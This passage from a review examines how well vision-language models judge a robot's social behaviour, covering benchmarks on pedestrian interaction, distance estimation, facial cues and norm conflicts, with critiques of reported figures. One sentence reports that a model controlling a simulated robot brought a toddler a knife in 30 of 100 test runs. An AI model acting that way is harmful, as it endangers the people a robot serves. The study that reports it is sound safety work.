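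The rule-based program does well with a little geometry, which suggests that many of the social questions require little social understanding. A typical scene has six or seven pedestrians, and most of them have no bearing on what the robot does, so a program can score well by treating nearly all of them as irrelevant. LLaVa-Next-Video, a small open model, probably did something like this on the yes-or-no questions. Its PA was between 0.75 and 0.79 on whether the robot and a pedestrian affect each other's movement, almost exactly the same as the rule-based program's, but it scored 0.08 when choosing which of five actions the robot should take towards a person.

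Munje and colleagues also counted the answers that no rater had given. For o4-mini, these were rare overall, at 6.4%. But they were distributed very unevenly when the question was what the robot in the video was doing in relation to a particular person:

| o4-mini's answer | Share of its answers | Proportion that no rater gave |
|---|---|---|
| Not considering the person | 83.7% | 2.7% |
| Avoiding | 7.7% | 20.6% |
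| Following | 3.6% | 31.3% |
| Yielding to | 3.2% | 57.1% |
| Overtaking | 1.8% | 50.0% |

The last two rows cover only about twenty answers, so their exact percentages mean little. Still, o4-mini agreed with people mainly about pedestrians the robot wasn't interacting with. It was much less reliable when it reported an interaction, which is what a reward for considerate driving depends on. In 54% of cases, GPT-4o answered that the robot was avoiding the person, and no rater agreed with nearly half of those answers. A robot trained on such answers might learn to make way for people who aren't going to cross its path.

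Most of the questions are about what is happening, and answering them requires no opinion on how a robot should behave. Only two are about what the robot *should* do. The one closest to a verdict on social appropriateness offers the choices avoid, overtake, not consider, follow and yield to. On that question, the majority answer scored 0.70 and the rule-based program 0.67. Scores varied widely among the VLMs. Gemini 2.0 (0.60) and o4-mini (0.62) scored above the average person (0.53), while GPT-4o (0.41) and the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.44) scored below.

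Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower PA than Gemini 2.0 but gave fewer answers that no rater supported (9.0% across the benchmark, against 15.0%). Its answers more often matched those of a minority of raters. A developer who can tolerate debatable verdicts but not absurd ones might prefer it.

People disagreed more about where things were than about who was affecting whom. The average person's PA was only 0.46 on where a pedestrian had been at the start, compared with 0.72 on whether that pedestrian affected the robot. One reason is that the position question has four possible answers and the other has two. Another is that nobody has defined where "ahead of the robot" ends and "to the left of the robot" begins. Low agreement among raters can therefore come from a vague question rather than from different ideas of good manners.

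To test whether poor perception was making Gemini 2.0's social answers worse, Munje and colleagues gave it the raters' majority answers to the spatial and spatiotemporal questions. Its PA rose from 0.64 to 0.78 on whether a person affects the robot, and from 0.60 to 0.65 on what the robot should do. The larger gain is a little suspect, because telling the model that someone is in the robot's way nearly answers the question. The smaller gain is probably the better estimate of how much correct perception would help a judge.

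In another test, the models had to pick the robot's next position from several candidates marked on the image. Munje and colleagues counted a choice as right if it matched where the human driver had gone. Without help, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose that position 36%, 37% and 34% of the time. With the raters' majority view of the scene added to the prompt, the figures rose to 46%, 47% and 42%. Adding a random description instead lowered all three scores, so the improvement came from the content of the raters' view, not just the extra text. These figures probably understate how many choices were acceptable, because only the position one driver chose counted as right.

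All five models date from 2025 or earlier. Munje and colleagues expected the larger versions of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to do better, and a current model may well beat the rule-based program. It would still need to be tested separately on the interactions, because a better overall score could come entirely from the pedestrians who don't matter.

### Scenes with more than one good answer

In *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared a VLM's choices of whole routes with people's. Experts drew three or four feasible paths on images from SCAND, and 54 participants each picked the one that matched how they would normally walk while respecting social norms. The researchers then asked a VLM to choose 12 times per image. They don't name this VLM, though elsewhere in the paper they use GPT-4o's answers to train a smaller model. They report that the VLM's two most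 frequent choices match the dominant human choices "in the majority of samples", and conclude that a VLM can judge which paths are socially acceptable.

The text gives no rate of agreement, so it's worth asking how often a judge that picked two paths at random would succeed. The answer depends on what counts as a match:

| What counts as a match | Chance with three paths | Chance with four paths |
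|---|---|---|
| The two picks include people's favourite path | 67% | 50% |
| The two picks include at least one of people's top two | 100% | 83% |
| The two picks are exactly people's top two | 33% | 17% |

A random judge would succeed on a majority of images with three paths and half of those with four under the first definition, and would almost always succeed under the second. Success in most samples would be good evidence of social judgement only under the third definition, and the paper does not make clear that it uses that one. Fang and colleagues may have found strong agreement, since their charts compare the full spread of human and VLM choices, but the claim as worded does not establish it. A more useful figure would be how often the VLM's most frequent choice was also the most frequent human choice, compared with the 33% or 25% expected from guessing.

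Participants were also asked which path they would take themselves, which is a slightly different question from which path a robot should take. A person who would squeeze past a photographer might still object if a large legged robot did the same. Fang and colleagues later tested their smaller model on such a robot, but they measured how long it spent inside zones they had defined around people and did not ask the people what they thought.

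Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAction-SocialNav*, allow for multiple good answers by labelling each scene with a set of acceptable actions, chosen from moving forward, forward-left or forward-right, turning left or right, and stopping. Following a fixed procedure, two annotators removed any action that would cause a collision or take the robot off drivable ground, ranked the rest by whether they kept a comfortable distance from people, and then ranked the socially safe actions by how much progress they made. They included stopping only when necessary or as a fallback. The test set contained 79 of the 789 labelled samples.

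| Model | First choice acceptable | Proposed actions outside the acceptable set | All proposed actions acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 64.2% | 0% |
| Claude (version not given) | 57.0% | 66.8% | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model | 76.0% | 26.4% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o's first choice was unacceptable in about 60% of scenes, even though several answers could count as right. One of GPT-4o's figures in the table is doubtful. By the paper's definitions, another measure should equal one minus twice the error rate. This holds for the fine-tuned model, but GPT-4o's error rate would have to be about 71% to fit, not the reported 64%.

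The comparison is also not quite fair to the general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues told them to list every executable action and rank the list by social safety and then efficiency, but did not say that stopping belongs on the list only when necessary. A robot can nearly always stop in an ordinary scene, so a model that followed the instructions would often list stopping when the annotators had not. The fine-tuned model could learn this convention from its 710 training examples. Some of its lead therefore probably comes from knowing how these two annotators label scenes rather than from better social judgment.

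The fine-tuned model also did worse in medium and difficult scenes, which had more pedestrians, obstacles or possible routes, than in easy ones. Its first choice was acceptable in 93% of easy scenes, 62% of medium ones and 71% of difficult ones. On difficult scenes, 42% of the actions it proposed were outside the acceptable set, compared with 5% on easy ones. As with o4-mini and the irrelevant pedestrians, the average overstates how dependable the model is in the situations where a robot most needs a judge.

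Two annotators applying a strict rule will produce consistent answers, but their agreement doesn't show that passers-by would judge the same actions acceptable. PA counts how many people support an answer. A set of acceptable actions only sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, so it can't show that a third of people would mind a particular action.

Another approach replaces the overall verdict with narrower questions. *WorldExam* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tests video-generation programs rather than robots, but its social scenes are familiar ones in which a moving figure comes too close to someone else. The judge, GPT-5.5, receives ten frames from each video and a checklist written for that scene. It decides, for instance, whether the movement created the intended conflict and whether at least one person affected by it responded in time. It must mark an item as not satisfied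 if the frames do not show it clearly. The score is the percentage of items marked as satisfied.

People can probably agree more easily on whether someone stepped aside than on whether a robot was polite. Treating unclear evidence strictly should also reduce false positives, where the judge approves behaviour that raters reject, though it will fail some good behaviour that happened out of view. But much of the social judgement then moves into the checklist. If no item covers a robot driving between two people who are talking, the judge can answer every question correctly and still miss what bothered them.

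### From written scenes to video

When raters use a numerical scale, researchers often report a correlation instead of a rate of agreement. The correlation is 1 if the judge's scores rise and fall exactly with people's, 0 if there is no such relationship, and −1 if the judge's scores rise exactly as people's fall. It does not depend on the general level of the scores, so a judge that gave every action one point more than people did would correlate perfectly with them and would still approve of some behaviour that they found unacceptable.

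In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) repeated three earlier studies of human opinion with language models in place of the participants. In one study, people watched 16 videos of a robot in an awkward situation, such as knocking a box off a table, and rated how much they wanted it to apologise, explain itself, ask for help and so on. GPT-4 received a written description of each video. Its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with people's, ranging from 0.94 for asking for help to 0.66 for carrying on without comment. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.54. But the models tended to give higher ratings than people did, especially for the robot stating what was happening or what it would do next.

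In another study, GPT-4 rated how desirable, intentional and surprising actions were, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with people's. The remaining study used actions that people judge differently depending on whether a human or a robot performs them, and no model came close to reproducing those differences. This is worrying for anyone who wants to use these models to judge robots, because a model that learned social norms from writing about people may apply them to robots unchanged.

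Wachowiak and colleagues also gave the original videos to a version of GPT-4 with vision, as still frames taken every three seconds, along with a transcript of the speech. Its ratings matched people's less well than the text-only model's did, partly because it correctly described fewer than half of the videos. The researchers had checked that a person could still understand the situations from the selected frames, so the missing footage does not explain the failure. The text-only model used descriptions written by people who had already worked out what was going on. Its high correlations with human ratings show that GPT-4 could predict roughly what people want from a robot when given a description of the situation.

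This result is from early 2024, and VLMs have become much better at handling video since then. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* used a later model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on recordings from a university café, where a hidden operator steered a robot, a rubbish bin on wheels, towards customers over five days. After watching a clip of a customer, the model had to describe the person's behaviour and decide whether the robot should approach, leave, or keep probing (waiting for a clearer signal).

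The model's accuracy depended on what had prompted the question. In 17 cases the robot had come within 1.2 metres of somebody who had not looked up, and the model handled 14 of these correctly (82%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 94%. These clips were also easier to judge, because a person who keeps eating and ignores a bin fairly clearly doesn't want to use it. When a glance had prompted the question, the model had to interpret the glance. Only 60% of its descriptions of those clips were accurate, but it chose the right action in 79 or 80 of the 108 clips (about 74%), depending on the prompting method.

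The model could therefore choose the right action after describing the scene wrongly. For example, missing a brief glance may not matter if the person then turns away. But developers cannot take a correct verdict as proof that the model understood the scene, and a model that reached it by luck may judge wrongly in another café.

The model's uncertainty was a poor guide to whether the person's behaviour was ambiguous. The robot was supposed to keep probing when the model was uncertain, but the reviewer judged this correct in only 15 of 33 cases across both methods. In the other 18, the model had missed a clear signal.

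All these figures come from a single expert reviewer, who read the model's answers before judging them. That makes it easier to accept a plausible one. Nobody checked how often a second reviewer would have reached the same conclusions. The original labelling of the recordings did have two experts, whose agreement on when the robot had seen enough to decide was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Kappa corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

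κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.81 means they agree about 90% of the time. But the researchers note that operators have different styles. Some stayed back if a person might not have noticed the robot, while others kept driving until there was no space left. An accuracy of 74% may partly reflect how closely the model's style matches this reviewer's.

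### Discomfort that people do not show

A judge can observe only behaviour, and people often hide what they feel. Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, studied this in conversations with robots, mostly without images. They used transcripts from 25 older adults who had each talked to a robot in Swedish for about seven minutes and then rated the experience. Five language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) read machine translations of the conversations. Each model then rated statements such as "The human appeared to enjoy talking with me" as if it were the robot.

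| What participants had rated | Correlation with the models' ratings (lowest to highest model) |
|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.46 to 0.72 |
| Interest | 0.34 to 0.67 |
| Satisfaction | 0.18 to 0.65 |
| Comfort (not finding the conversation strange) | −0.67 to −0.44 |

The models gave very consistent answers when asked the same question again, with intraclass correlations from 0.82 for GPT-3.5 to at least 0.99 for the Claude models. They were just as consistent about comfort, where they were wrong, so consistency doesn't show that a model's judgments are right.

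With 25 participants, a correlation of 0.72 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.45 to 0.87. Lockwood and colleagues also ran a simpler program that scores text by how positive its words are, and it reached 0.67 for enjoyment and 0.56 for satisfaction. Much of the models' success on those questions may therefore come from detecting positive words. On interest, however, the best model scored about twice as high as the simple program. None of the models' ratings agreed significantly with those of three human experts who had rated the overall quality of each conversation.

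The negative correlations for comfort are harder to explain. If the transcripts contained no information about discomfort, the correlations should have been close to zero. Lockwood and colleagues suggest that participants who found the robot strange often talked about how new it was to speak to one, and that the models treated their curiosity as a sign of ease. Seven participants reported both high enjoyment and high strangeness, and the models rated all seven as comfortable.

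Lockwood and colleagues looked for the same pattern in artificial conversations that ranged from happy to hostile. The models' strangeness ratings were exactly opposite to the conversations' friendliness, which the researchers treat as a repeat of the failure. But a sensible judge would also find hostile conversations stranger than happy ones. The result is a failure only if the researchers had already reversed the scale so that high scores meant comfort, and it is unclear from the paper whether they had.

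A small live test gives more direct evidence. Four members of the laboratory talked to a Nao, a small humanoid robot running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model received camera images in three of the conversations. Two participants discussed souls and consciousness with the robot. Both afterwards gave the conversation the maximum strangeness rating of 5, while the model rated it 1. One of them became steadily more uneasy, going from 2 to 5 over four turns, while the model's rating stayed at 2. The model did better with a participant who ended a guessing game by saying they didn't want to talk to the robot any more. It lowered its rating for enjoyment from 4 to 2 and raised its rating for strangeness from 1 to 3.

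Lockwood and colleagues also tried adding emotion labels and pictures of faces to the written transcripts, but neither improved the ratings of comfort. Another model had inferred the labels from the text, and an image generator had made the faces to match them, so neither added new information about the participants. This result is therefore only weak evidence about whether real faces would help a judge. In the live test, the model had real photographs of the two people who found the conversation strangest, and it still failed to detect their discomfort.

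A pedestrian annoyed by a delivery robot is even less likely to say so. They may step aside silently, and on the robot's camera this can look the same as gladly making room.

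## Errors about distance, movement and facial expression

A camera image is flat, so a VLM has to infer how far away a person is, which way she is heading and what she is about to do. If any of these inferences is wrong, the model can misjudge the robot's behavior even if it has learned the right social norms. For example, a model that has learned that robots should keep out of people's personal space will still approve an intrusion if it overestimates the distance between the robot and the person.

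### A mistake of thirty centimetres

The usual yardstick for personal space comes from the anthropologist Edward T. Hall, who described four zones in *The Hidden Dimension* (1966). In rounded metric figures they are:

| Zone | Distance | Whom people usually keep there |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | up to 0.45 m | Partners, close family |
| Personal | 0.45 to 1.2 m | Friends |
| Social | 1.2 to 3.6 m | Colleagues, strangers they deal with |
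| Public | beyond 3.6 m | Speakers, passers-by |

Suppose the delivery robot stops 1.0 metre from a stranger, and the judge applies the rule that a robot should stay out of a stranger's personal zone. The robot is inside that zone, so the judge should object. If the judge estimates the distance as 1.3 metres, it places the robot in the social zone and approves. This is a false positive, even though the judge applied the rule correctly. The same 0.3-metre error would have done no harm at 2.5 metres, because 2.5 and 2.8 metres are both in the social zone.

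An error of this size can arise quite easily. For a simple camera,

distance = focal length × real height ÷ height in the image.

The focal length is a property of the camera, and the height in the image can be measured, but the person's real height has to come from another source. A 1.3-metre child standing 1.0 metre away looks as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult at 1.31 metres, so a model that assumes an adult's height makes the mistake in the example. Other clues, such as where the feet meet the floor, can correct it, but at one metre the feet may be out of view. The error systematically places children too far away, so a policy trained on such verdicts could learn to pass them too closely.

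Movement requires at least two distances:

approach speed = (earlier distance − later distance) ÷ time between them.

If a person is standing still 2.0 metres from a stationary robot, and the model puts her at 2.2 metres in one frame and 1.9 metres half a second later, she appears to be approaching at 0.6 metres per second. A constant proportional error doesn't affect the estimated time until a person and the robot meet, because someone whom the model always places 30% too far away also seems to approach 30% too fast. The model could then be right about whether the robot will be in her way but wrong about whether it is too close. A VLM doesn't necessarily do these calculations, but it needs the same information to reach a sound verdict.

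### Four levels of danger

In August 2026, Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, tested whether VLMs can recognise Hall's zones from a robot's camera. They took 1,243 images from JRDB, a dataset that a mobile robot recorded indoors and outdoors, and sorted them by hand into four levels:

- High (222 images): a person is within close personal space, and a collision or discomfort will follow unless the robot acts at once.
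- Moderate (407): a person is in the personal or close social zone, and the robot should adjust its path.
- Low (299): a person is present at a safe social distance.
- Minimum (315): there is no proxemic risk.

Rudas and Kuzmenko tested SmolVLM2, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, three open models with 2.2 to 4 billion parameters, small enough to run locally. Each model had to give a danger level and draw a box around the person concerned. They then fine-tuned the models on 200 images, 50 for each danger level, from videos that they did not use for testing. The first round of fine-tuning adjusted a small part of each network, and the second adjusted a larger part.

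Besides accuracy, they report recall for the high level, which is the share of high-danger images that a model recognised, and a weighted F1 score. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of a model's answers for a level that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The weighted version averages the F1 scores of the four levels, weighting each by how common that level is. The last column below gives the average overlap between the model's box and the correct one, calculated as the area they share divided by the total area they cover together.

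| Model | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Recall, high danger | Box overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |
| InternVL, before fine-tuning | 0.304 | 0.228 | 0.026 | 0.127 |
| InternVL, first round | 0.300 | 0.230 | 0.033 | 0.124 |
| Qwen, before fine-tuning | 0.280 | 0.219 | 0.395 | 0.459 |
| Qwen, first round | 0.254 | 0.211 | 0.432 | 0.413 |
| Qwen, second round | 0.276 | 0.234 | 0.440 | 0.419 |
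| SmolVLM, before fine-tuning | 0.288 | 0.212 | 0.016 | 0.061 |
| SmolVLM, first round | 0.289 | 0.238 | 0.069 | 0.046 |
| SmolVLM, second round | 0.274 | 0.227 | 0.055 | 0.051 |

All the accuracies are below the 33% a program would get by always answering "moderate". InternVL and SmolVLM missed more than 90% of the high-danger scenes, so as judges they would have approved nearly every serious intrusion. Fine-tuning hardly changed this. Rudas and Kuzmenko think 200 images were probably too few.

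The figures in the table are averages over three prompts, all using the same zone definitions. A brief prompt gave the best weighted F1 (0.303) but a recall of only 0.122 for high danger. A prompt that led the model through the visual cues step by step raised that recall to 0.316 but lowered F1 to 0.249. A medium-length prompt scored between the two on both measures. Small differences in F1 deserve little weight here because the paper reports 0.290 for its best single configuration, which is lower than its average for the brief prompt.

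Qwen reached a recall of 0.79 for high danger with the step-by-step prompt and the first round of fine-tuning, but its precision at that level was very low. It recognised two of the other levels only 10% and 2% of the time. High recall for one level does not make the ratings useful for training, because a program that rated every scene as high danger would have perfect recall for that level, yet a robot could not learn from it which of two approaches was better.

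If a model reached the right danger level by finding the right person, its boxes should fit better when its answers are correct. But the average overlap was 0.204 for correctly classified images and 0.215 for the others. Even for Qwen, which drew by far the best boxes, the overlap was 0.488 on the high-danger scenes it recognised and 0.464 on those it missed. A correct answer was therefore not evidence that the model had identified the person who made the scene dangerous. It might have responded to something else, such as how crowded the place looked. However, the model has to write out each box as an answer, so it could in principle use the right part of an image and still report the coordinates badly.

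Rudas and Kuzmenko assigned the levels by eye, without exact distance thresholds, and acknowledge that this may have introduced errors. They also did not test the large commercial models that many developers would use as judges, so the result may not hold for those models.

### Distance and motion compared with people

Larger models do better, but in tests from 2025 and 2026 they still did much worse than people. The tests used measured positions as reference answers, so their results, unlike the spatial scores in SocialNav-SUB, do not depend on how much raters agreed.

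*EgoProx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses video from head-mounted cameras worn by people walking around, cooking or handling objects. Its 2,405 questions concern distances to objects, not to other people. Some ask how the wearer must turn to face something, some ask which way to walk to reach an object that has gone out of view, and others ask where the next contact with an object will happen. "Approximate" questions ask for a rough distance or angle, and "relative" ones for a direction such as front-left. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

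| Question | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning or looking, approximate | 63% | 43% | 33% |
| Turning or looking, relative | 75% | 37% | 40% |
| Walking to a goal, approximate | 60% | 37% | 41% |
| Walking to a goal, relative | 63% | 29% | 35% |
| Next contact, approximate | 82% | 50% | 46% |
| Next contact, relative | 85% | 45% | 45% |

People were far from perfect at finding their way to something they could no longer see, but when asked for the direction, both models scored closer to chance than to people. Larger size alone helped little, as a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters scored 29% on the approximate walking questions and a related model with 7 billion scored 27%.

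Training helped more. After training on 800 examples of the turning and looking questions, the smaller Qwen model rose from 39% to 65% on approximate questions about the next contact, a kind of question it had not trained on. Li and colleagues conclude that the model already had spatial knowledge and needed to learn how to use it. Their training left the part of the network that processes images unchanged, which supports this conclusion. But the model gained only about five points on the relative version of the next-contact questions and on the walking questions. Some of the 26-point gain may have come from learning how the benchmark divides distances and angles into answer options.

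*Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (Gholami, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ego3D-Bench, a set of more than 8,600 questions about street scenes from vehicles with five to seven cameras. A model has to combine several views to answer them. Gholami and colleagues also tried giving each VLM a written list of coordinates for the objects mentioned in the question. One program finds the objects, and a second estimates their depth from the images.

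| Question | Chance | People | Gemini 1.5 Pro | With coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the vehicle | 26% | 78% | 51% | 65% |
| Distance between two objects | 26% | 57% | 36% | 62% |
| Where one object is, as seen from another | 24% | 100% | 49% | 67% |
| Whether the vehicle's own movement brings it closer to something | 50% | 100% | 88% | 94% |
| Whether an object's movement brings it closer to another | 51% | 95% | 71% | 91% |
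| Travel time at a given speed | 24% | 73% | 38% | 58% |

People answered the questions about directions almost without error but had much more trouble with exact distances. When given the coordinates, Gemini beat them at judging the distance between two objects. It remained far behind them at taking another object's viewpoint, which a judge would need to do to tell, for instance, that a robot is approaching someone from behind. The movement questions are also easier than they sound, because they specify a direction of travel and ask what would follow, whereas a judge of a real encounter first has to work out which way people are going.

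Gemini is an old model by now, and the scenes are much larger than a corridor. When it estimated distances from the vehicle, its root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight, was 10.7 metres, and the coordinates reduced it to 6.6 metres. Errors at close range are presumably smaller, but neither figure justifies trusting a model to distinguish 1.0 metres from 1.3. The added depths were also estimates. The program sets the scale by comparing the objects it finds with familiar sizes, including 1.7 metres for a person. If a 1.3-metre child were the only familiar object in view, it would place everything about 31% too far away, the same error as in the opening example.

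### Training on spatial questions and measuring depth

One remedy is to train the VLM on spatial questions about pedestrians. Writing these by hand takes a lot of work, so Kong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AutoSpatial*, used a rule-based program to generate them from robot recordings that already included the pedestrians' positions and paths. For each pedestrian, the program produces a question and an answer such as "slightly to the right, at a very close distance, moving towards west", where north is the direction the robot faces. It also adds a prediction and advice, such as slowing down for a person who is about to cross. Kong and colleagues added 72 scenes with human-written answers, choosing scenes with crowds or groups that the program described badly. They then fine-tuned a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters on the combined data.

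The researchers scored the models' answers about position and direction in 573 new images, giving half a point for a near miss such as "northeast" for "north". They also had three larger models grade the actions that the fine-tuned models recommended in a different set of social scenes.

| Training | Position and direction (out of 1) | Action, graded by GPT-4o (out of 10) | Action, graded by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (out of 10) |
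|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.376 | 5.46 | 4.80 |
| 72 human-written scenes | 0.404 | 5.79 | 5.34 |
| Automatic questions | 0.680 | 5.73 | 4.83 |
| Both | 0.710 | 6.29 | 6.39 |

The automatic questions account for nearly all of the spatial improvement, but alone they barely changed Claude's grades for the recommended actions. Better spatial answers led to clearly better actions only when the model was also trained on the human-written scenes. Seven human evaluators, who ranked three of the models on 49 scenes, also preferred the actions of the model with both kinds of training. Its average rank was 1.43, compared with 2.03 for the model trained only on the human-written scenes and 2.55 for the original.

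This training would not help in the opening example, because AutoSpatial describes everything under 3 metres as "very close", so a robot at 1.0 metre and one at 1.3 metres get the same label. The program could use narrower classes, but the model would still have to tell them apart in a flat image.

A robot with a lidar can measure the distance instead. Liao, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *G2-Nav*, give the measuring to the lidar and leave the VLM to decide how much each person matters:

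1. An object detector draws a box around each person or object in the camera image.
2. The program looks up the lidar points that fall inside the box, picks the cluster that seems to belong to the object, and records its position. Changes between frames give its velocity.
3. The VLM receives recent images with this information. It discards irrelevant objects and gives the others a social score from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more immediate danger. A person walking the robot's way, whom it could follow, gets −1.
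4. The VLM also checks the measurements against the images, with questions such as whether a car looks 20 metres away. If the depth seems wrong, the program discards the cluster and looks for another. If the direction seems wrong, the object's score goes up.
5. The planner adds up the costs at each point on a map, including

social cost = Σ (social score × a hill centred on the measured position).

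The hill's shape depends on the object's velocity, and the robot looks for a path where the total cost is low.

The check in the fourth step is necessary because the box around a person also contains some of the background. If the program picks the wrong cluster, it may record her as standing at the wall behind her. The lidar measures distance precisely, and a VLM that can't tell 1.0 metre from 1.3 may well notice when the recorded distance is wrong by several metres.

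On 83 recordings from SCAND, G2-Nav's planned paths were on average 0.55 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.97 metres when the same VLM chose among sampled paths. Removing the social scores from G2-Nav raised this distance to 1.12 metres, while removing the check on the measurements raised it only to 0.57. Liao and colleagues also ran both systems six times through a crowded campus corridor about 150 metres long. A supervisor had to stop the path-choosing system 21 times, 10 of them to prevent a collision, and never had to stop G2-Nav. G2-Nav spent 6.9 seconds per run within 0.3 metres of an obstacle, compared with 10.2 seconds for the path-choosing system.

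These results favour the whole design, but they do not show how much measured depth helped, because every version of G2-Nav used the lidar. Similarity to a driver and distance from obstacles are also only indirect evidence of good manners, and the evaluation included no ratings from the people in the corridor.

A lidar can still remove the error in the opening example. It typically measures distance to within a few centimetres, so a person 1.0 metre away is recorded at about 1.0 metre, provided the program has matched the points to the right person. A developer can then put the distance in the question, or leave the VLM out and use ordinary code to determine the zone. The same goes for speed and direction of travel. But a lidar scan does not show whether two people are in conversation, or that a person standing still has just decided to move. Kong and colleagues report that their model, despite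 its spatial training, sometimes made errors about where people were looking or which way their bodies were turned.

### Faces and missed cues

A face might show annoyance before the person acts on it. *Bad Idea or Good Prediction?*, a Cornell paper presented at the human-robot interaction conference HRI 2026, compared how well models predicted the outcome of a situation from the scene and from onlookers' faces. Given the scene, the models did about as well as people or better. Given the faces, they were right only 44.5 to 53.8% of the time. Guessing would score 50% if there were two equally common outcomes.

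Predicting an outcome from an onlooker's face and recognising that a pedestrian minds a robot are different tasks, but both depend on reading facial expressions. A developer should therefore be wary of a judge that approves a close pass because the person "looks comfortable". The person's actions, such as stopping or changing course, are probably a better basis for a verdict. But the model must still follow events correctly, which GPT-4 with vision often failed to do in the study by Wachowiak and colleagues.

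A model can also know a norm and fail to notice that the scene calls for it. In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had VLMs control a household robot through 750 scored episodes in simulated homes. The models followed written customs well. When the researchers reversed a family's rules, the models repeated 56 of their 57 successes under the original ones. Yet in episodes about safety, even the best model failed 14% of the time, and some failures came from overlooking familiar dangers such as an electrical appliance in water. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, by Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic, makes a more direct comparison. It tested five Claude models on the same six everyday situations, both as written hypotheticals and as tasks for a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. When it controlled the robot, Claude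 Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, and they attribute many of the failures to models not understanding their surroundings. Both studies test models that control robots, so their evidence about judges is indirect. A judge doesn't have to search a kitchen or plan a route, which may make its task easier, but it still has to notice that the robot is holding a knife and that the person reaching for it is a small child.

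## Errors about which norms apply, how strictly and in which culture

A judge that sees a scene correctly can still reach the wrong verdict. Suppose two colleagues are talking in a corridor, 1.5 metres apart, and one of them has just waved a delivery robot through. The judge may apply the norm against interrupting a conversation, although the wave gave the robot permission. It may pick the right norm but treat a slightly hasty pass as a serious offence. Or it may object that the robot kept left, in a country where keeping left is the norm. Adding lidar would not correct these mistakes. Nearly all the evidence about them comes from tests in which people, not robots, follow or break the norms.

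### Choosing the wrong norm

Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *EGONORMIA*, tested whether VLMs can tell which norm should win when several conflict. Their 1,853 multiple-choice questions concern 1,077 videos from Ego4D, a collection of first-person recordings. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud. Cooperation calls for helping and safety for keeping a distance, and the correct answer is to get to dry ground first. The researchers built the questions in four steps:

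1. They sampled clips from many different activities and settings.
2. A VLM wrote four possible next actions for each clip, with a justification for each. One was meant to be right, and the other three suited a slightly altered version of the situation. "None" became the fifth option.
3. Language models removed implausible answers and questions that a model could answer without the video.
4. Two people checked the intended answer and marked every action that would be socially sensible. The researchers settled any disagreements.

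A model has to pick the most appropriate action, pick the justification for that action, and list all the sensible actions. The score for the list is the number of actions that appear in both the model's list and the people's, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Who answered | Action and justification both right | Overlap on sensible actions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.4% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.7% | 56.7% |
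| o4-mini | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5 VL | 41.5% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o | 39.8% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without the video | 22.1% | 41.4% |
| Same option every time | 25.3% | 40.5% |

The human score of 92% comes from scenes where the right behaviour is fairly clear. Rezaei and colleagues discarded 58% of their initial material, and every remaining question has a settled answer. Even so, the best model got nearly half of these questions wrong. In SocialNav-SUB, which kept the disagreements, the average person agreed with other raters only 53% of the time on what the robot should do.

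Gemini 2.5 Flash was best at finding the most appropriate action, but Qwen2.5 VL and GPT-4o were better at telling which actions were acceptable at all. The second ability matters at least as much to a developer who wants to use a model's judgments as a reward, because a robot in training tries many actions and few are the best choice.

To find out why models failed, Rezaei and colleagues read the written reasoning of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 questions. They attribute more than 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25% to perception. In most of the norm errors, the model misjudged whether an action suited the situation at all (sensibility), and in the rest it put the wrong norm first (prioritisation). This split probably understates perception errors, because a cue the model overlooks will not appear in its reasoning.

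Prioritisation errors made up a larger share of errors for Gemini than for GPT-4o, and a still larger share for people. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that more capable models struggle more with ranking norms, but the share could also rise because better models make fewer of the cruder errors. For example, if GPT-4o made 10 prioritisation errors among 60 errors and Gemini made 10 among 46, the share would rise from 17% to 22%, although both models ranked norms equally badly.

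Giving GPT-4o five solved questions about similar situations raised its score on held-out questions from 39.8% to 49.2%, while five random ones raised it only to 41.3%. The researchers also tried the method on eleven clips filmed from a robot's viewpoint. GPT-4o went from one correct answer to five, and people got eight, but eleven clips are too few for a reliable estimate. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better, but several newer models did poorly in the tests of cultural norms described below.

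### Applying a norm too strictly or too loosely

A model's strictness in applying norms causes the most harm when it varies from one action to another, or when a developer treats every score above a fixed threshold as approval.

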